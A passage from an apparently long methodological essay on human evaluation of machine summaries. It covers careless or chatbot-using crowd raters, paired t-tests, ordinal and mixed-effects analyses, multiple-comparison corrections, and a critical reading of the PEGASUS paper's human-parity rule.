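Teachers and crowd workers agreed that GPT-2's grammar was fine. On the other qualities, the teachers saw an obvious difference between GPT-2's stories and human-written ones. Crowd workers who saw one story at a time barely noticed it, and the size of the difference in their ratings varied by day. They did much better when they saw both stories together. The PEGASUS raters also saw the model's summary and the reference on the same page, so their study avoided the worst of this problem.

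Even when they saw human and machine stories side by side, crowd workers' ratings for coherence, relevance and likability showed only about two-thirds of the gap that teachers' ratings did. Inattention would have this effect. Karpinska and colleagues worked out how long people spent on each story from the interval between submissions, because Amazon's timer kept running while a worker had several tasks open. One worker with a recorded average of 360 seconds per story had actually spent 22. On average, about 42 percent of the ratings came from workers who typically took less than 40 seconds to read a story of up to 150 words and give it four scores. Crowd workers sped up when they reached the machine stories, while the teachers slowed from 70 to 87 seconds per story because they were trying to make sense of them.

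Careless ratings shrink the measured gap between human and model summaries. Suppose careful raters would give the human summaries an average of 4.0 and the model's 3.5, but 40 percent of the ratings come from people who click at random between 1 and 5. Random clicks average 3 for both sets of summaries, so the human average becomes 0.6 × 4.0 + 0.4 × 3, or 3.6, the model's becomes 3.3, and the gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3. In general, if a share *p* of the ratings comes from people who ignore the text, the measured gap is (1 − *p*) times the real one. The gap shrinks by the same amount if careless raters give everything a 4.

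Rating more documents can't fix this, because the average will only get closer to 0.3. Random errors are different because they cancel out over many summaries. If a careful rater is sometimes a point too generous and sometimes a point too harsh, the gap stays the same size on average, and more ratings make it easier to detect.

Both problems make a statistical test less likely to detect a difference between human and machine summaries. If a study finds that the human summaries are clearly better even though some raters clicked at random, the real lead is probably larger than the measured one. If it finds no difference, the summaries may be equally good, or the raters may not have read them.

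The PEGASUS researchers took the median of three ratings for each summary, which doesn't help when at least two of the three raters are careless. This happens for about 3 percent of summaries if one rating in ten is careless, and for about 35 percent if four in ten are.

Skimming can shrink the gap between human and machine summaries, and could even reverse it. A rater who reads the summaries but not the document can judge the prose but has to guess whether the facts are right, so the measured gap moves closer to the difference in fluency. Many CNN/DailyMail references are bullet points joined into a paragraph, as Fabbri and colleagues note. A model that writes smoother sentences could be rated above such a reference even if it got more of the facts wrong.

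### Finding careful raters

Stricter platform requirements don't reliably keep out raters who rush. When Karpinska and colleagues raised the minimum approval rate to 99 percent and the minimum number of completed tasks (HITs) to 10,000, 35 percent of the ratings still came from people who worked too fast. Clients on Mechanical Turk rarely rejected even bad work, so nearly everyone had a high approval rate.

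Paying crowd raters more does not necessarily improve their work either. Gillick and Liu found that raising the pay from 7 to 10 cents made the work worse. They suspect the lower rate put off people who were only there for the money. They rejected nearly 30 percent of the work they received because workers had finished in under 25 seconds, usually giving a 10 for everything.

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) tested 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had approval rates of at least 99 percent. After some training, each worker judged three summaries on six yes-or-no questions, such as whether everything in the summary appeared in the article. A highlighted instruction in the last document told workers to ignore the task and choose particular answers, and 62 of them missed it. Only 26 of the 200 passed the whole test with few or no mistakes. The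 researchers then gave these 26 a longer job of ten HITs with four summaries each, and 12 finished it.

Those 12 workers were invited to a final task, in which they compared summaries with a reference and scored how much information the two shared. Eight completed it, with an alpha of 0.53. Another 276 workers who had not taken the tests did the same task, with an alpha of 0.08. Discarding the fast workers from this larger group made almost no difference, and taking medians over groups of five raised alpha only to 0.19. Finding the 12 good workers cost 514 dollars, or about 43 dollars each, which is cheap if they go on to rate thousands of summaries.

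Zhang and colleagues then compared the selected workers' scores with experts' on 50 questions. The correlation was 0.03, similar to the SummEval result, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the sample was too small to distinguish good raters from useless ones. The experiment shows only that the tests selected workers who agreed with each other. GPT-4's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.83, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96.

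Recruiting on a newer platform did not ensure that workers read carefully. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, hired 124 native English speakers through Prolific to mark errors in short promotional summaries of hotels. Each worker read ten summaries, including two attention checks. One check described a hotel in Dubai as having views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. Only 24 percent of the workers passed both checks, although all of them knew that passing earned a bonus of 4.60 pounds an hour on top of the basic 8. Two people marked each summary, so if the workers who passed were spread evenly, both markers had passed for only about 6 percent of the summaries.

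Crowd workers often marked errors that weren't there. The company's own specialists checked 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32 of them. The researchers think that people who couldn't quickly find a fact in a long hotel description assumed the writer had made it up. In a comparison with human writers, such false alarms would affect both sides, but they would do more harm to whichever writer included more details, which could be the better one.

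Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that crowd workers are unsuitable for tasks that combine long texts with subjective judgment. The evidence in favor of crowd workers comes from a task that researchers deliberately kept short. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, asked Mechanical Turk workers whether one summary sentence was consistent with the source. Workers saw only the nine most relevant source sentences, with the closest matches in darker green, and had to write a short explanation if they answered no.

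To qualify, workers had to answer at least two of three test questions correctly and explain their answers. Fewer than 15 percent of those who started the test passed. The researchers kept mixing in sentences whose answers they already knew. If a worker's accuracy on these dropped too low, the researchers threw out all of that worker's answers and had other workers redo them.

Professional news editors had already checked seven sets of 150 machine summaries in full, against the complete articles. Dreyer and colleagues compared the share of factual summaries in each set according to the editors with the share according to the crowd, and found a correlation of 0.88. They also sent 600 other summaries to the crowd twice, several weeks apart, and got factuality rates of 91.2 and 92.0 percent.

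The repeat is impressive, but the correlation is uncertain because it is based on only seven points. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.4 to 0.98. The correlation also compares averages over 150 summaries, so the crowd and the editors could disagree about many individual summaries and still produce similar averages. This matters little when comparing a model with human writers, which mainly requires accurate averages. However, a high correlation does not rule out a constant error, such as a crowd that always overestimates the share of factual summaries by 5 percentage points. That error would cancel out of a comparison only if it were the same for human and machine text, which this check did not test because all its summaries were machine-written.

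The success may also be limited to questions of this type. A worker can check a sentence against nine others in a minute. Judging whether a summary includes the most important points requires reading the whole document, and highlighting can't replace that reading unless someone decides in advance what is important. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) describes earlier work which found that crowd workers could judge some dimensions of quality, but that experts were needed to judge usefulness and the absence of repetition.

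Entry tests tend to exclude most people. About 13 percent of workers passed the first test in *A Needle in a Haystack*, and a 2026 comparison of language models with human writers admitted 167 of 787 candidates (21 percent). The PEGASUS study had no entry test. Many of its raters would probably have failed tests like these. If so, any real gap between PEGASUS and the reference summaries was larger than the measured gap.

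Experts are also inconsistent. The 2009 evaluation included 226 pairs of summaries with identical text, and the expert who scored both summaries in a pair gave them the same score only 53 percent of the time. When Karpinska and colleagues brought two of their teachers together to rescore stories they had disagreed about, a teacher rejected their own earlier score in about 20 percent of cases. The two teachers settled 80 percent of their disagreements through discussion, which crowd workers rarely have the chance to do.

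### Raters who ask a language model

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, crowd workers who don't want to read have been able to use a language model instead of clicking at random. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to write summaries, recorded their keystrokes and ran the results through a detector. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. By 2026 the platform was much worse. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compares the same five-minute survey on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, with about 50 people on each. The detection methods flagged 83.7 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants and 8 percent of the Prolific participants. About 41 percent of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific, so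 some apparently separate participants may have been working together or may have been the same person.

Some Prolific participants also use language models to answer questions. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that 34 percent admitted doing so for open-ended questions.

These figures all come from writing tasks. Rating a summary takes only a few clicks, so raters have less reason to use a chatbot, but they also leave no text for a detector to examine. It is unknown how many raters use one. The PEGASUS ratings date from 2019, so they don't have this problem.

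When crowd workers secretly use chatbots, the effect on a measured gap differs from that of random clicking. A language model's scores are based on the document and may be closer to an expert's than a hurried worker's are, as GPT-4's were in *A Needle in a Haystack*. Secret chatbot use could therefore make a comparison between two old models more accurate. But it could distort a comparison with human writers, because language models may favour their own output, as Schmidtová and colleagues point out. Random clicks shrink a human lead towards zero, but this bias could turn it into a lead for the machine.

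The usual safeguards wouldn't detect crowd workers who use chatbots to rate summaries. If three workers paste the same summary into the same chatbot, their scores will be similar and alpha will go up, even though the study now has only one judge. Attention checks may even select for such workers. Two of the language models that Schmidtová and colleagues tested passed a check that placed the Hudson River in Dubai, and most of the people failed it.

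### After Mechanical Turk

Amazon gave only five weeks' notice that it would close Mechanical Turk in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). The company had stopped accepting new customers in July, and the only reason it gave for the closure was an "assessment" of its services.

Many academic researchers had already moved to Prolific because of concerns about data quality that predated ChatGPT by years. Others use CloudResearch, which screens workers. When Zhang and colleagues hired eight people through it for their final task, alpha was 0.51, almost the same as for the workers they had selected themselves, and each person cost slightly more. CloudResearch workers did less well at a related task in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), where 165 people from its Connect platform sorted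 political and other texts into categories and agreed less with the original human coders than language models did.

The remaining option is to hire experts, which can cost only a little more. Karpinska and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers $144 to rate 200 stories and paid English teachers they knew $187.50 for the same work. Three certified teachers hired through Upwork, a freelancing site, charged $262.50. They also rated the human stories clearly above GPT-2's for coherence, relevance and likability.

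## The paired t-test and its alternatives

Even if every rater is careful, the scores cover only a sample of documents. With a different 100 BBC articles, the average scores for the model and the references in the PEGASUS paper would have been slightly different. The paper uses the paired t-test to account for this variation, which takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

### Subtracting document by document

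Some documents are harder to summarize than others. A football report usually has an obvious main point, while a rambling Reddit post may have none, and any summary of it is likely to score badly. This variation doesn't depend on who wrote the summary, but it can hide a small gap between the average scores of the model and reference summaries. Subtracting the reference's score from the model's score on the same document removes this variation, because the document's difficulty affects both scores.

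Here are invented scores for ten documents:

| Document | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Model | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Difference | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The references average 3.2 and the model 3.1, so the mean paired difference is −0.1. The standard deviation of the differences, which measures how widely they spread around their mean, is 0.88. The t-test combines these two numbers with the number of documents, *n*:

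t = mean difference ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √n)

The part in brackets is the standard error, which is how much the mean difference typically varies between samples of documents. Here it is 0.88 ÷ √10, or 0.28, so t is −0.1 ÷ 0.28, or −0.36, which means the gap is about a third of the size that chance would typically produce.

Without pairing, the standard error would be 0.37, and reducing it to 0.28 would take about 18 documents instead of ten. Pairing reduces the standard error because the model's scores tend to be high on the documents where the reference's are high (their correlation is 0.46). If the two sets of scores were uncorrelated, pairing would not reduce it.

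### What a p-value of 0.73 means

The test's null hypothesis is that the mean difference over all documents of this kind is zero. If that is true and the test's other assumptions hold, t follows a known bell-shaped curve. For ten documents, about 73 percent of samples would then give a t at least 0.36 from zero in either direction. This proportion, 0.73, is the p-value.

By convention, researchers call a difference significant if p is below 0.05. When there is no true difference, this rule gives a false alarm in 5 percent of studies. A study of how people rate machine translation, *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (Wei, Kocmi and Federmann, 2022), describes only two possible outcomes of a test. The evidence is either strong enough to reject the null hypothesis or insufficient. Neither outcome confirms that two systems are equally good.

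The calculation that gives 0.73 assumes that the model is as good as the human writers, so 0.73 can't be read as a 73 percent chance that this is true.

A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value alone. For ten documents, the 95 percent interval is the mean difference plus or minus 2.26 standard errors, which gives −0.73 to 0.53. If researchers repeated the whole study many times with new documents, about 95 percent of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true mean difference. The interval includes zero whenever p is above 0.05, so readers can use it to tell whether the difference is significant. They can also see that the model could plausibly be anywhere from nearly three quarters of a point worse than the references to half a point better, a wide range on a five-point scale. Readers can't see this range if a paper reports only "no significant difference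 (p = 0.73)".

The interval narrows with the square root of the number of documents. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, 100 documents would give an interval from −0.27 to 0.07. With 400, the same gap of a tenth of a point would be significant, with p about 0.02. A p-value can't show whether a gap that small matters.

### Is a 2 as far from a 1 as a 5 is from a 4?

Subtracting scores treats every step on the scale as equal. Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal, so they rank summaries without fixing the distances between them. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) argues that nobody can verify that a rater sees the steps as equal, and that averaging the scores can therefore reverse the rater's real preference between two systems.

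Suppose the references score 3 on all ten documents, while the model scores 4 on eight of them and 1 on the other two, where it made up the main event. The model has the higher average, 3.4 to 3.0. But a rater may feel that a false summary is much worse than a poor one, and that a 1 should be four points below a 2 instead of one. Replacing each 1 with −2 lowers the model's average to 2.8, below that of the references. This reversal requires a rater who feels strongly about false summaries and a model that is usually good but occasionally terrible. Both are plausible, and a model that sometimes hallucinates fits the second description.

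According to a 2019 survey cited in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, 31 of 38 papers that used Likert scales treated the scores as evenly spaced numbers, and only one gave a reason for doing so.

The practice has a respectable defence. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016), which uses methods of this kind to analyse ratings of computer-collected sentences, cites a 2010 paper by Norman, who argues that researchers can use them on Likert scales "with no fear of coming to the wrong conclusion". The usual argument is that averaging over many documents makes the t-test robust. Each paired difference is a whole number between −4 and 4, so the individual differences don't follow a bell curve. But the average of 100 such differences nearly follows one across repeated samples, which is what the t-test requires.

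This argument is right about the p-value, which the odd shape of the scores will seldom distort much with 100 documents. But it doesn't show that the average is the right thing to compare. In the example with the two false summaries, a t-test on enough documents would correctly show that the model's higher average wasn't due to chance, but a rater who hates false summaries would still prefer the references.

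#### Ranks and random swaps

Many textbooks recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for ordinal scores. It drops the documents on which the two summaries tied and ranks the remaining differences by size, ignoring their direction. It then compares the sum of the ranks that favour the model with the sum of those that favour the reference. In the ten-document example, seven differences remain, all of one point, so each gets the average rank of 4. The ranks add up to 12 for the model's three wins and 16 for the reference's four. This is the most even split possible with seven documents, so p is 1.

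Ranking limits the influence of a few extreme differences, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of unequal steps. The test still begins by subtracting scores, so a fall from 5 to 3 gets a higher rank than a fall from 2 to 1, even if the rater considers the second fall more serious. Dropping ties is also a problem in a study of human parity. If the model and the reference tied on 90 of 100 documents, the test in its usual form would use only the other ten, although the 90 ties are good evidence that the two are close.

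A permutation test replaces the bell curve with brute force. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes a version for comparing two translation systems, and it works the same way for ratings:

1. Calculate the mean difference between the model and the reference.
2. Pick a random subset of the documents and swap the two scores on each, as if the model had written the reference and the other way round.
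3. Recalculate the mean difference, and repeat thousands of times with new random subsets.
4. Count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large, in either direction, as the real one. That share is the p-value.

If it makes no difference who wrote a summary, the real result should look like a typical shuffled one. Ten documents allow only 1,024 sets of swaps, so a computer can try them all. In the example, every set leaves a gap at least as large as the observed 0.1, so p is again 1.

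A permutation test on the mean takes very little computing, but small samples give coarse p-values. If the two summaries' ratings differ by one point on each of seven documents, a six-to-one split gives a p-value of 0.125, and only a seven-to-zero split gives one below 0.05. With 100 documents, the test will usually agree closely with the t-test. It also compares average ratings, so it raises the same doubt about whether the steps on the rating scale are equal.

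#### Estimating the steps

Ordinal regression does not require the steps between scores to be equal. In an ordered probit model, one type of ordinal regression, each summary has an unobserved quality on a continuous scale. Four thresholds, estimated from the ratings, divide this scale into the five possible scores.

Comparing mean scores understates improvement most near the top of the scale. Suppose the thresholds between scores are one unit apart and centred on the middle of the scale, and the quality of a writer's summaries has a standard deviation of one unit. If an average writer improves by half a unit, their mean score rises from 3.0 to about 3.5. If an excellent writer improves by the same amount, their mean rises only from 4.6 to 4.8, because most of their scores were already 5s. The second improvement therefore looks less than half as large as the first.

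In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) measured how much statistical power researchers lose by doing this. They fitted ordered probit models to real ratings of computer-generated text and used the results to simulate new rating studies in which one system was truly better. They analysed each simulated study with both an ordinal model and a linear model, which treated the scores as evenly spaced. The ordinal model detected the true difference more often, especially when the difference was small and the ratings were noisy. With 50 texts, it did about as well as the linear model with 100.

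Halving the number of texts would save a lot of work, but the comparison somewhat favours the ordinal model because Howcroft and Rieser generated their artificial ratings from a model of the same type, and real ratings may not fit it as well. Howcroft and Rieser also ran only 100 simulations for each setting, so each detection rate could be off by up to about 10 percentage points. The ordinal model's advantage nearly disappeared when raters and texts varied very little. It is easy to believe that the ordinal model needs fewer texts, but how many fewer will differ from study to study.

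Ordinal regression also has practical drawbacks. It needs specialised software, and the result is a distance on a hidden scale, which is harder to explain than "0.2 points out of 5". However, if the simpler analysis makes real gaps harder to detect by treating ordinal scores as distances, a model that is worse than the human writers is more likely to be judged equal to them.

### When a few people do all the rating

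The t-test also assumes that the paired differences are independent of each other. This fails when the same people rate many documents, because pairing removes the effect of a rater's strictness but not of their preferences. For example, someone who likes short summaries will favour the briefer writer on every document.

Suppose three people each rate the same 100 documents. On average, one scores the model 0.6 points above the references, another scores it 0.4 above, and the third scores it 0.1 below. The mean difference is 0.3 points in the model's favour. If the differences for each document, averaged over the three raters, have a standard deviation of 1, a paired t-test across the documents gives a t of 3 and a p-value of about 0.003, which looks like strong evidence. But a researcher who treats the three raters as the sample has only three differences to test, and gets a t of 1.4 and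 a p-value of about 0.29.

Both calculations are correct. The one that gives p = 0.003 tests whether these three readers would also favour the model on other documents, and the one that gives p = 0.29 tests whether other readers would favour it. A claim that a model writes as well as humans is presumably about readers in general, so the second test is the relevant one.

The reason becomes clear if each paired difference is split into its parts:

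difference = true gap + rater's taste + document's suitability + noise

"Suitability" means that some documents happen to suit the model better than the human writer. When every rater scores every document, the uncertainty in the average (its squared standard error) is the sum of three terms:

- the variance of the raters' tastes, divided by the number of raters;
- the variance of the documents' suitability, divided by the number of documents;
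- the variance of the noise, divided by the number of judgements.

A t-test on document averages doesn't account for the variation due to raters' taste. The raters' combined taste shifts every document's average by the same amount, so it doesn't add to the spread of the differences. Rating more documents doesn't reduce this variation, which depends only on the number of raters.

Steen and Markert used ratings simulated from their own data on CNN/DailyMail summaries to measure the tests' false positive rate. They made all the systems equally good but kept the raters' different tastes, so any significant difference was a false positive. Each simulated study had 100 documents and three judgements per summary. When only three raters did all the work, the false positive rate was about 40 percent instead of the intended 5 percent. With 60 raters, it was still about 3 points too high. The permutation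 test had the same problem as the t-test, because swapping scores document by document also treats the documents as independent.

The standard remedy is a mixed-effects model, which estimates the terms in the equation separately. It treats the raters and documents in a study as samples from larger populations, and allows each rater to be stricter or more generous than average and to favour one system. Researchers can also handle the unequal steps by combining it with ordinal regression, as Steen and Markert did with their own ratings. On a seven-point scale for coherence, BART averaged 5.25 and the human references 4.33, a significant difference even after the analysis allowed for the raters' tastes. The references scored higher for avoiding repetition, 6.14 to 5.85, but not significantly. The raters never saw the articles, so BART's advantage concerns only the prose.

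A simpler option is to design the study so that ordinary tests work. In Steen and Markert's design, each block of five documents has its own raters. Averaging all the differences within each block turns 100 documents into 20 numbers that share no raters, so researchers can safely run a t-test or permutation test on them. In simulations with enough blocks, this method detected differences about as well as the mixed-effects model.

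Both remedies require researchers to record who gave each score. If they keep only the median of three raters' scores for each summary, as many do, they can no longer estimate each rater's taste. Averaging by block also requires planning, because some workers on a crowd platform will rate as many documents as they can unless the researchers set a limit. With only a handful of raters, a correct analysis may find almost nothing significant, even after researchers have paid for hundreds of judgements, because so few people can reveal little about readers in general.

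Ignoring differences in workers' taste makes a false lead more likely for both human and model summaries, while treating ordinal scores as evenly spaced tends to hide real leads. We can't expect the two errors to cancel out. The PEGASUS paper ran its t-tests on medians and didn't report how many workers took part, so readers can't tell how much taste affected its p-values.

### Many tests at once

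Each test at the 0.05 threshold has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests. The PEGASUS paper compares three models with the references in one experiment and four in another, each on three datasets, which makes 21 comparisons. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 66 percent at the 0.05 threshold and 19 percent at the paper's stricter threshold of 0.01. These figures are approximate because several models share the same references, so the tests are not independent.

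The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 21 tests, 0.05 becomes about 0.0024, and the chance of any false alarm stays below 5 percent whether or not the tests are independent. The correction also makes real differences harder to detect. With 100 documents, a gap has to be about one and a half times as large to count as significant as it would without the correction. The Holm method gives the same protection and never detects fewer differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 21, the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ 20, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is above its threshold. Even so, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* notes that researchers who run several tests don't always adjust their thresholds.

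A Bonferroni correction can make it easier to claim human parity without good evidence. It protects against reporting a difference that doesn't exist, which is the right precaution when claiming that a new model beats an old one. But suppose the human references score higher than a model's summaries, with a p-value of 0.02. After correction for 21 tests, that difference is no longer significant, and the researchers can report that they found no significant difference from human writers. To show that the model is not worse, they need to rule out a deficit larger than some margin, which a non-significant result doesn't do.

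Checking the results while ratings are still coming in also amounts to running many tests. A researcher who calculates p after every 20 documents and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 has several chances of a false alarm. A researcher who hopes for no difference could stop before there are enough ratings to reveal one. Wei and colleagues recommend interim testing, a method from medical trials in which researchers decide in advance how many times they will check the results and use thresholds that account for the extra checks. They tested it on translation ratings from Microsoft, where it could reduce the number of judgements by 18 percent without making differences harder to detect. The reduction comes from stopping early when one system is clearly better, so it would be smaller in a study where two writers are nearly equal.

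### How often researchers test at all

Steen and Markert surveyed 95 summarization rating studies from 2017 to 2019 and found that 47 had no statistical analysis of the ratings. Another 16 used t-tests, and 18 used analysis of variance, which extends the t-test to more than two systems and also assumes independent ratings. They knew of no earlier summarization study that had used a mixed-effects model.

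Significance testing seems to be rarer in research on text generation as a whole. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a 2021 survey by van der Lee and colleagues in which only 23 percent of papers report a statistical analysis and 13 percent state a hypothesis. In its own count of conference papers from 2021, 12 of the 48 papers with human ratings (25 percent) test for significance, and none estimates in advance how many ratings it needs.

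The most recent survey, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), suggests little progress. It covers 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 with human evaluations of long machine-written texts, including 26 papers on summarization. Fewer than one in ten report a standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval for the ratings, so most give average scores with no direct indication of their precision. None uses a power calculation to choose its sample size. The survey did not count significance tests, and some of the papers without these measures of precision may give p-values, so it doesn't prove that practice has become worse since 2021.

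Readers usually can't calculate the precision themselves because researchers rarely publish individual scores. Only one of the 48 papers counted in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* released its ratings.

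## What the PEGASUS ratings showed and what they could have missed

The PEGASUS researchers didn't publish their raters' individual scores either, but their paper gives an average score for each set of summaries and a p-value for each comparison with the references. Those figures are enough to estimate how large a difference had to be for the study to detect it.

### The scores

In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared the references with three models they had fine-tuned on all the available training references. Two were versions of PEGASUS that had gone through pretraining, the first stage of training, one on news articles and the other on web pages. The third was a smaller model without pretraining. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 5, with the p-value of the paired t-test against the references in brackets.

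| Summaries | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit TIFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| PEGASUS, pretrained on news | 3.0 (0.6) | 3.6 (0.0001) | 3.2 (0.7) |
| PEGASUS, pretrained on web pages | 3.1 (0.7) | 3.5 (0.009) | 3.1 (0.3) |
| Smaller model, no pretraining | 2.0 (3 × 10⁻¹⁰) | 2.9 (0.06) | 1.4 (5 × 10⁻²³) |

The second experiment tested how many human summaries PEGASUS needs to learn from. The researchers took the version pretrained on news and fine-tuned it on 10, 100, 1,000 or all of the training references.

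| Summaries | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit TIFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| PEGASUS, 10 references | 2.8 (0.1) | 3.4 (0.007) | 2.6 (0.006) |
| PEGASUS, 100 references | 3.2 (0.5) | 3.4 (0.08) | 2.1 (4 × 10⁻⁸) |
| PEGASUS, 1,000 references | 3.4 (0.3) | 3.6 (0.07) | 2.7 (0.01) |
| PEGASUS, all references | 3.4 (0.3) | 3.3 (0.1) | 2.8 (0.05) |

The researchers counted a model as reaching human performance unless it scored worse than the references with a p-value below 0.01. By this rule, 16 of the 21 comparisons are successes. The model without pretraining failed on both XSum and Reddit, and PEGASUS failed on Reddit when it learned from 10, 100 or 1,000 summaries.

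### A lead, a tie and a deficit

On CNN/DailyMail, raters preferred PEGASUS to the references. In the first experiment, the version pretrained on news led by half a point, with a p-value of 0.0001. That lead would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 21 comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.0024. The web version also led, but its p-value of 0.009 is above that threshold.

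The journalists' reference summaries also scored only 0.2 points above the model without pretraining, which scored 0.7 points below PEGASUS. Raters could evidently tell a good model from a weak one on this dataset, and they rated the references closer to the weak one. PEGASUS may therefore have led as much because raters disliked the references as because its own summaries were good.

Later ratings on the same dataset gave a similar result. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers score summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 1 to 5 for how well they captured the key points. The references averaged 2.9, and four models averaged between 3.2 and 3.8. The order at the top and bottom was the same when workers scored the summaries without seeing the articles, so part of the preference did not depend on what the articles said. Length may explain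 some of it. Across 12 systems, including PEGASUS and two of those four models, the average score correlated with the average summary length at 0.88. PEGASUS summaries averaged about 66 words on this dataset, and the references about 55. A longer summary can also contain more of the key points, so the correlation doesn't prove that raters rewarded length for its own sake.

On XSum, the fully trained PEGASUS matched the reference summaries in the first experiment and scored 0.2 points higher in the second. Neither result was close to statistically significant.

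The Reddit results are less consistent. The same fully trained model matched the references at 3.2 in the first experiment, but scored 2.8 against their 3.3 in the second. The second result still counted as human performance because its p-value of 0.05 was above the 0.01 threshold. PEGASUS was also judged to match human performance on CNN/Daily Mail, where it scored half a point higher than the journalists.

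Zhang and colleagues conclude that PEGASUS needed the full training set to match people on Reddit, unlike on the news datasets, perhaps because Reddit users write in varied styles. The evidence for this is thin, because the version trained on 1,000 summaries failed with an average rating of 2.7, while the version trained on the full set passed with only 2.8. Both averages are at least half a point below the references.

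### Weak models that pass the rule

The study included a model without pretraining as a weak baseline, to show how much pretraining helps. Raters scored it one point below the references on XSum and 1.8 points below on Reddit. On CNN/DailyMail it scored 2.9 against the references' 3.1, with a p-value of 0.06, so by the paper's rule it also reached human performance. The researchers don't claim this in their text, although the result meets the same rule as the successes they do claim.

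The result for the XSum model fine-tuned on ten summaries is stranger. Its ROUGE-2 was 3.45, barely above the 3.00 it scored without fine-tuning and far below the 24.56 of the fully trained version. Yet raters gave its summaries 2.8 against 3.2 for the references, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.1).

The ten-example model's low ROUGE-2 doesn't prove that its summaries were bad. Pretraining had taught it to write sentences that would fit into a news article, and it may have produced readable, relevant text that looked nothing like a BBC summary. The raters apparently found it much better than the model without pretraining, which had a ROUGE-2 of 10.83 on XSum but scored only 2.0 in the first experiment. But the ten-example model was rated 0.4 points below the references and 0.6 points below the fully trained version. If both versions match human performance, human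 performance covers more than half a point on a scale four points long.

In their blog post, Liu and Zhao say that PEGASUS reached human-like performance on the two news datasets after only 1,000 examples, and suggest that large collections of human summaries are no longer necessary. Under the rule in the paper, they could have said the same of ten examples, so they were more careful than the rule required.

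The strict threshold makes passing easier, just as a Bonferroni correction would, because a model passes unless the test finds it significantly worse than the references. With the precision of the first experiment, a model had to trail the references by about 0.26 points to fail at 0.05, and by about 0.34 points to fail at 0.01. At 0.001, it could trail by 0.44 points and still pass. With a threshold of 10⁻²³, even the model that scored 1.4 on Reddit against 3.2 for the references would have counted as reaching human performance.

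*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) had already used this kind of rule, defining human parity as the lack of a statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations on a test set. Under either rule, researchers can improve a model's chances of passing by rating fewer documents. If the PEGASUS researchers had rated 25 documents per dataset instead of 100 and found the same averages, the half-point lead on CNN/DailyMail would have had a p-value of about 0.054. A model half a point behind the human summaries would have had the same p-value and passed easily.

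### Four summaries out of five

The second experiment left out one of the five summaries for each document, so a given model's summary and the reference appeared together on only about 60 percent of documents. The paper doesn't give the number of documents in this experiment. If it was 100, as in the first, each paired t-test used about 60 pairs.

This also affects how to read the averages in the table. Each set of summaries was rated on about 80 documents, so the reference's average includes about 20 documents on which nobody rated the model's summary, and the model's average includes about 20 on which nobody rated the reference. A rambling Reddit post rated only with the model's summary would lower the model's average without affecting the reference's. The difference between the two printed averages therefore includes variation between documents, which pairing normally removes.

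The CNN/DailyMail column suggests that the effect was substantial. The model that learned from ten summaries scored 0.2 points above the references, with a p-value of 0.007, while the one that learned from 1,000 scored 0.4 points above them, with a p-value of 0.07. If both comparisons had used the same documents and the scores had varied by similar amounts, the larger lead would have had the smaller p-value. Most likely, the tests used only the shared documents, while the averages used all of them.

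The half-point Reddit deficit is therefore approximate. On the documents where raters saw both summaries, it could have been a third of a point or well over half a point. The p-value of 0.05 is more reliable, because the test could only have used documents with both scores.

### How small a difference the study could detect

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* gives an example in which 65 percent of people prefer one chatbot to another. A researcher will get a significant result more than 80 percent of the time by asking 100 people, but only about 30 percent of the time by asking 25. Without a significant result, the researcher may report that people like the chatbots equally.

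Researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent power. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference a study would detect with that power. It depends on the significance threshold and the standard error, and readers can calculate the standard error of the PEGASUS comparisons from the published numbers.

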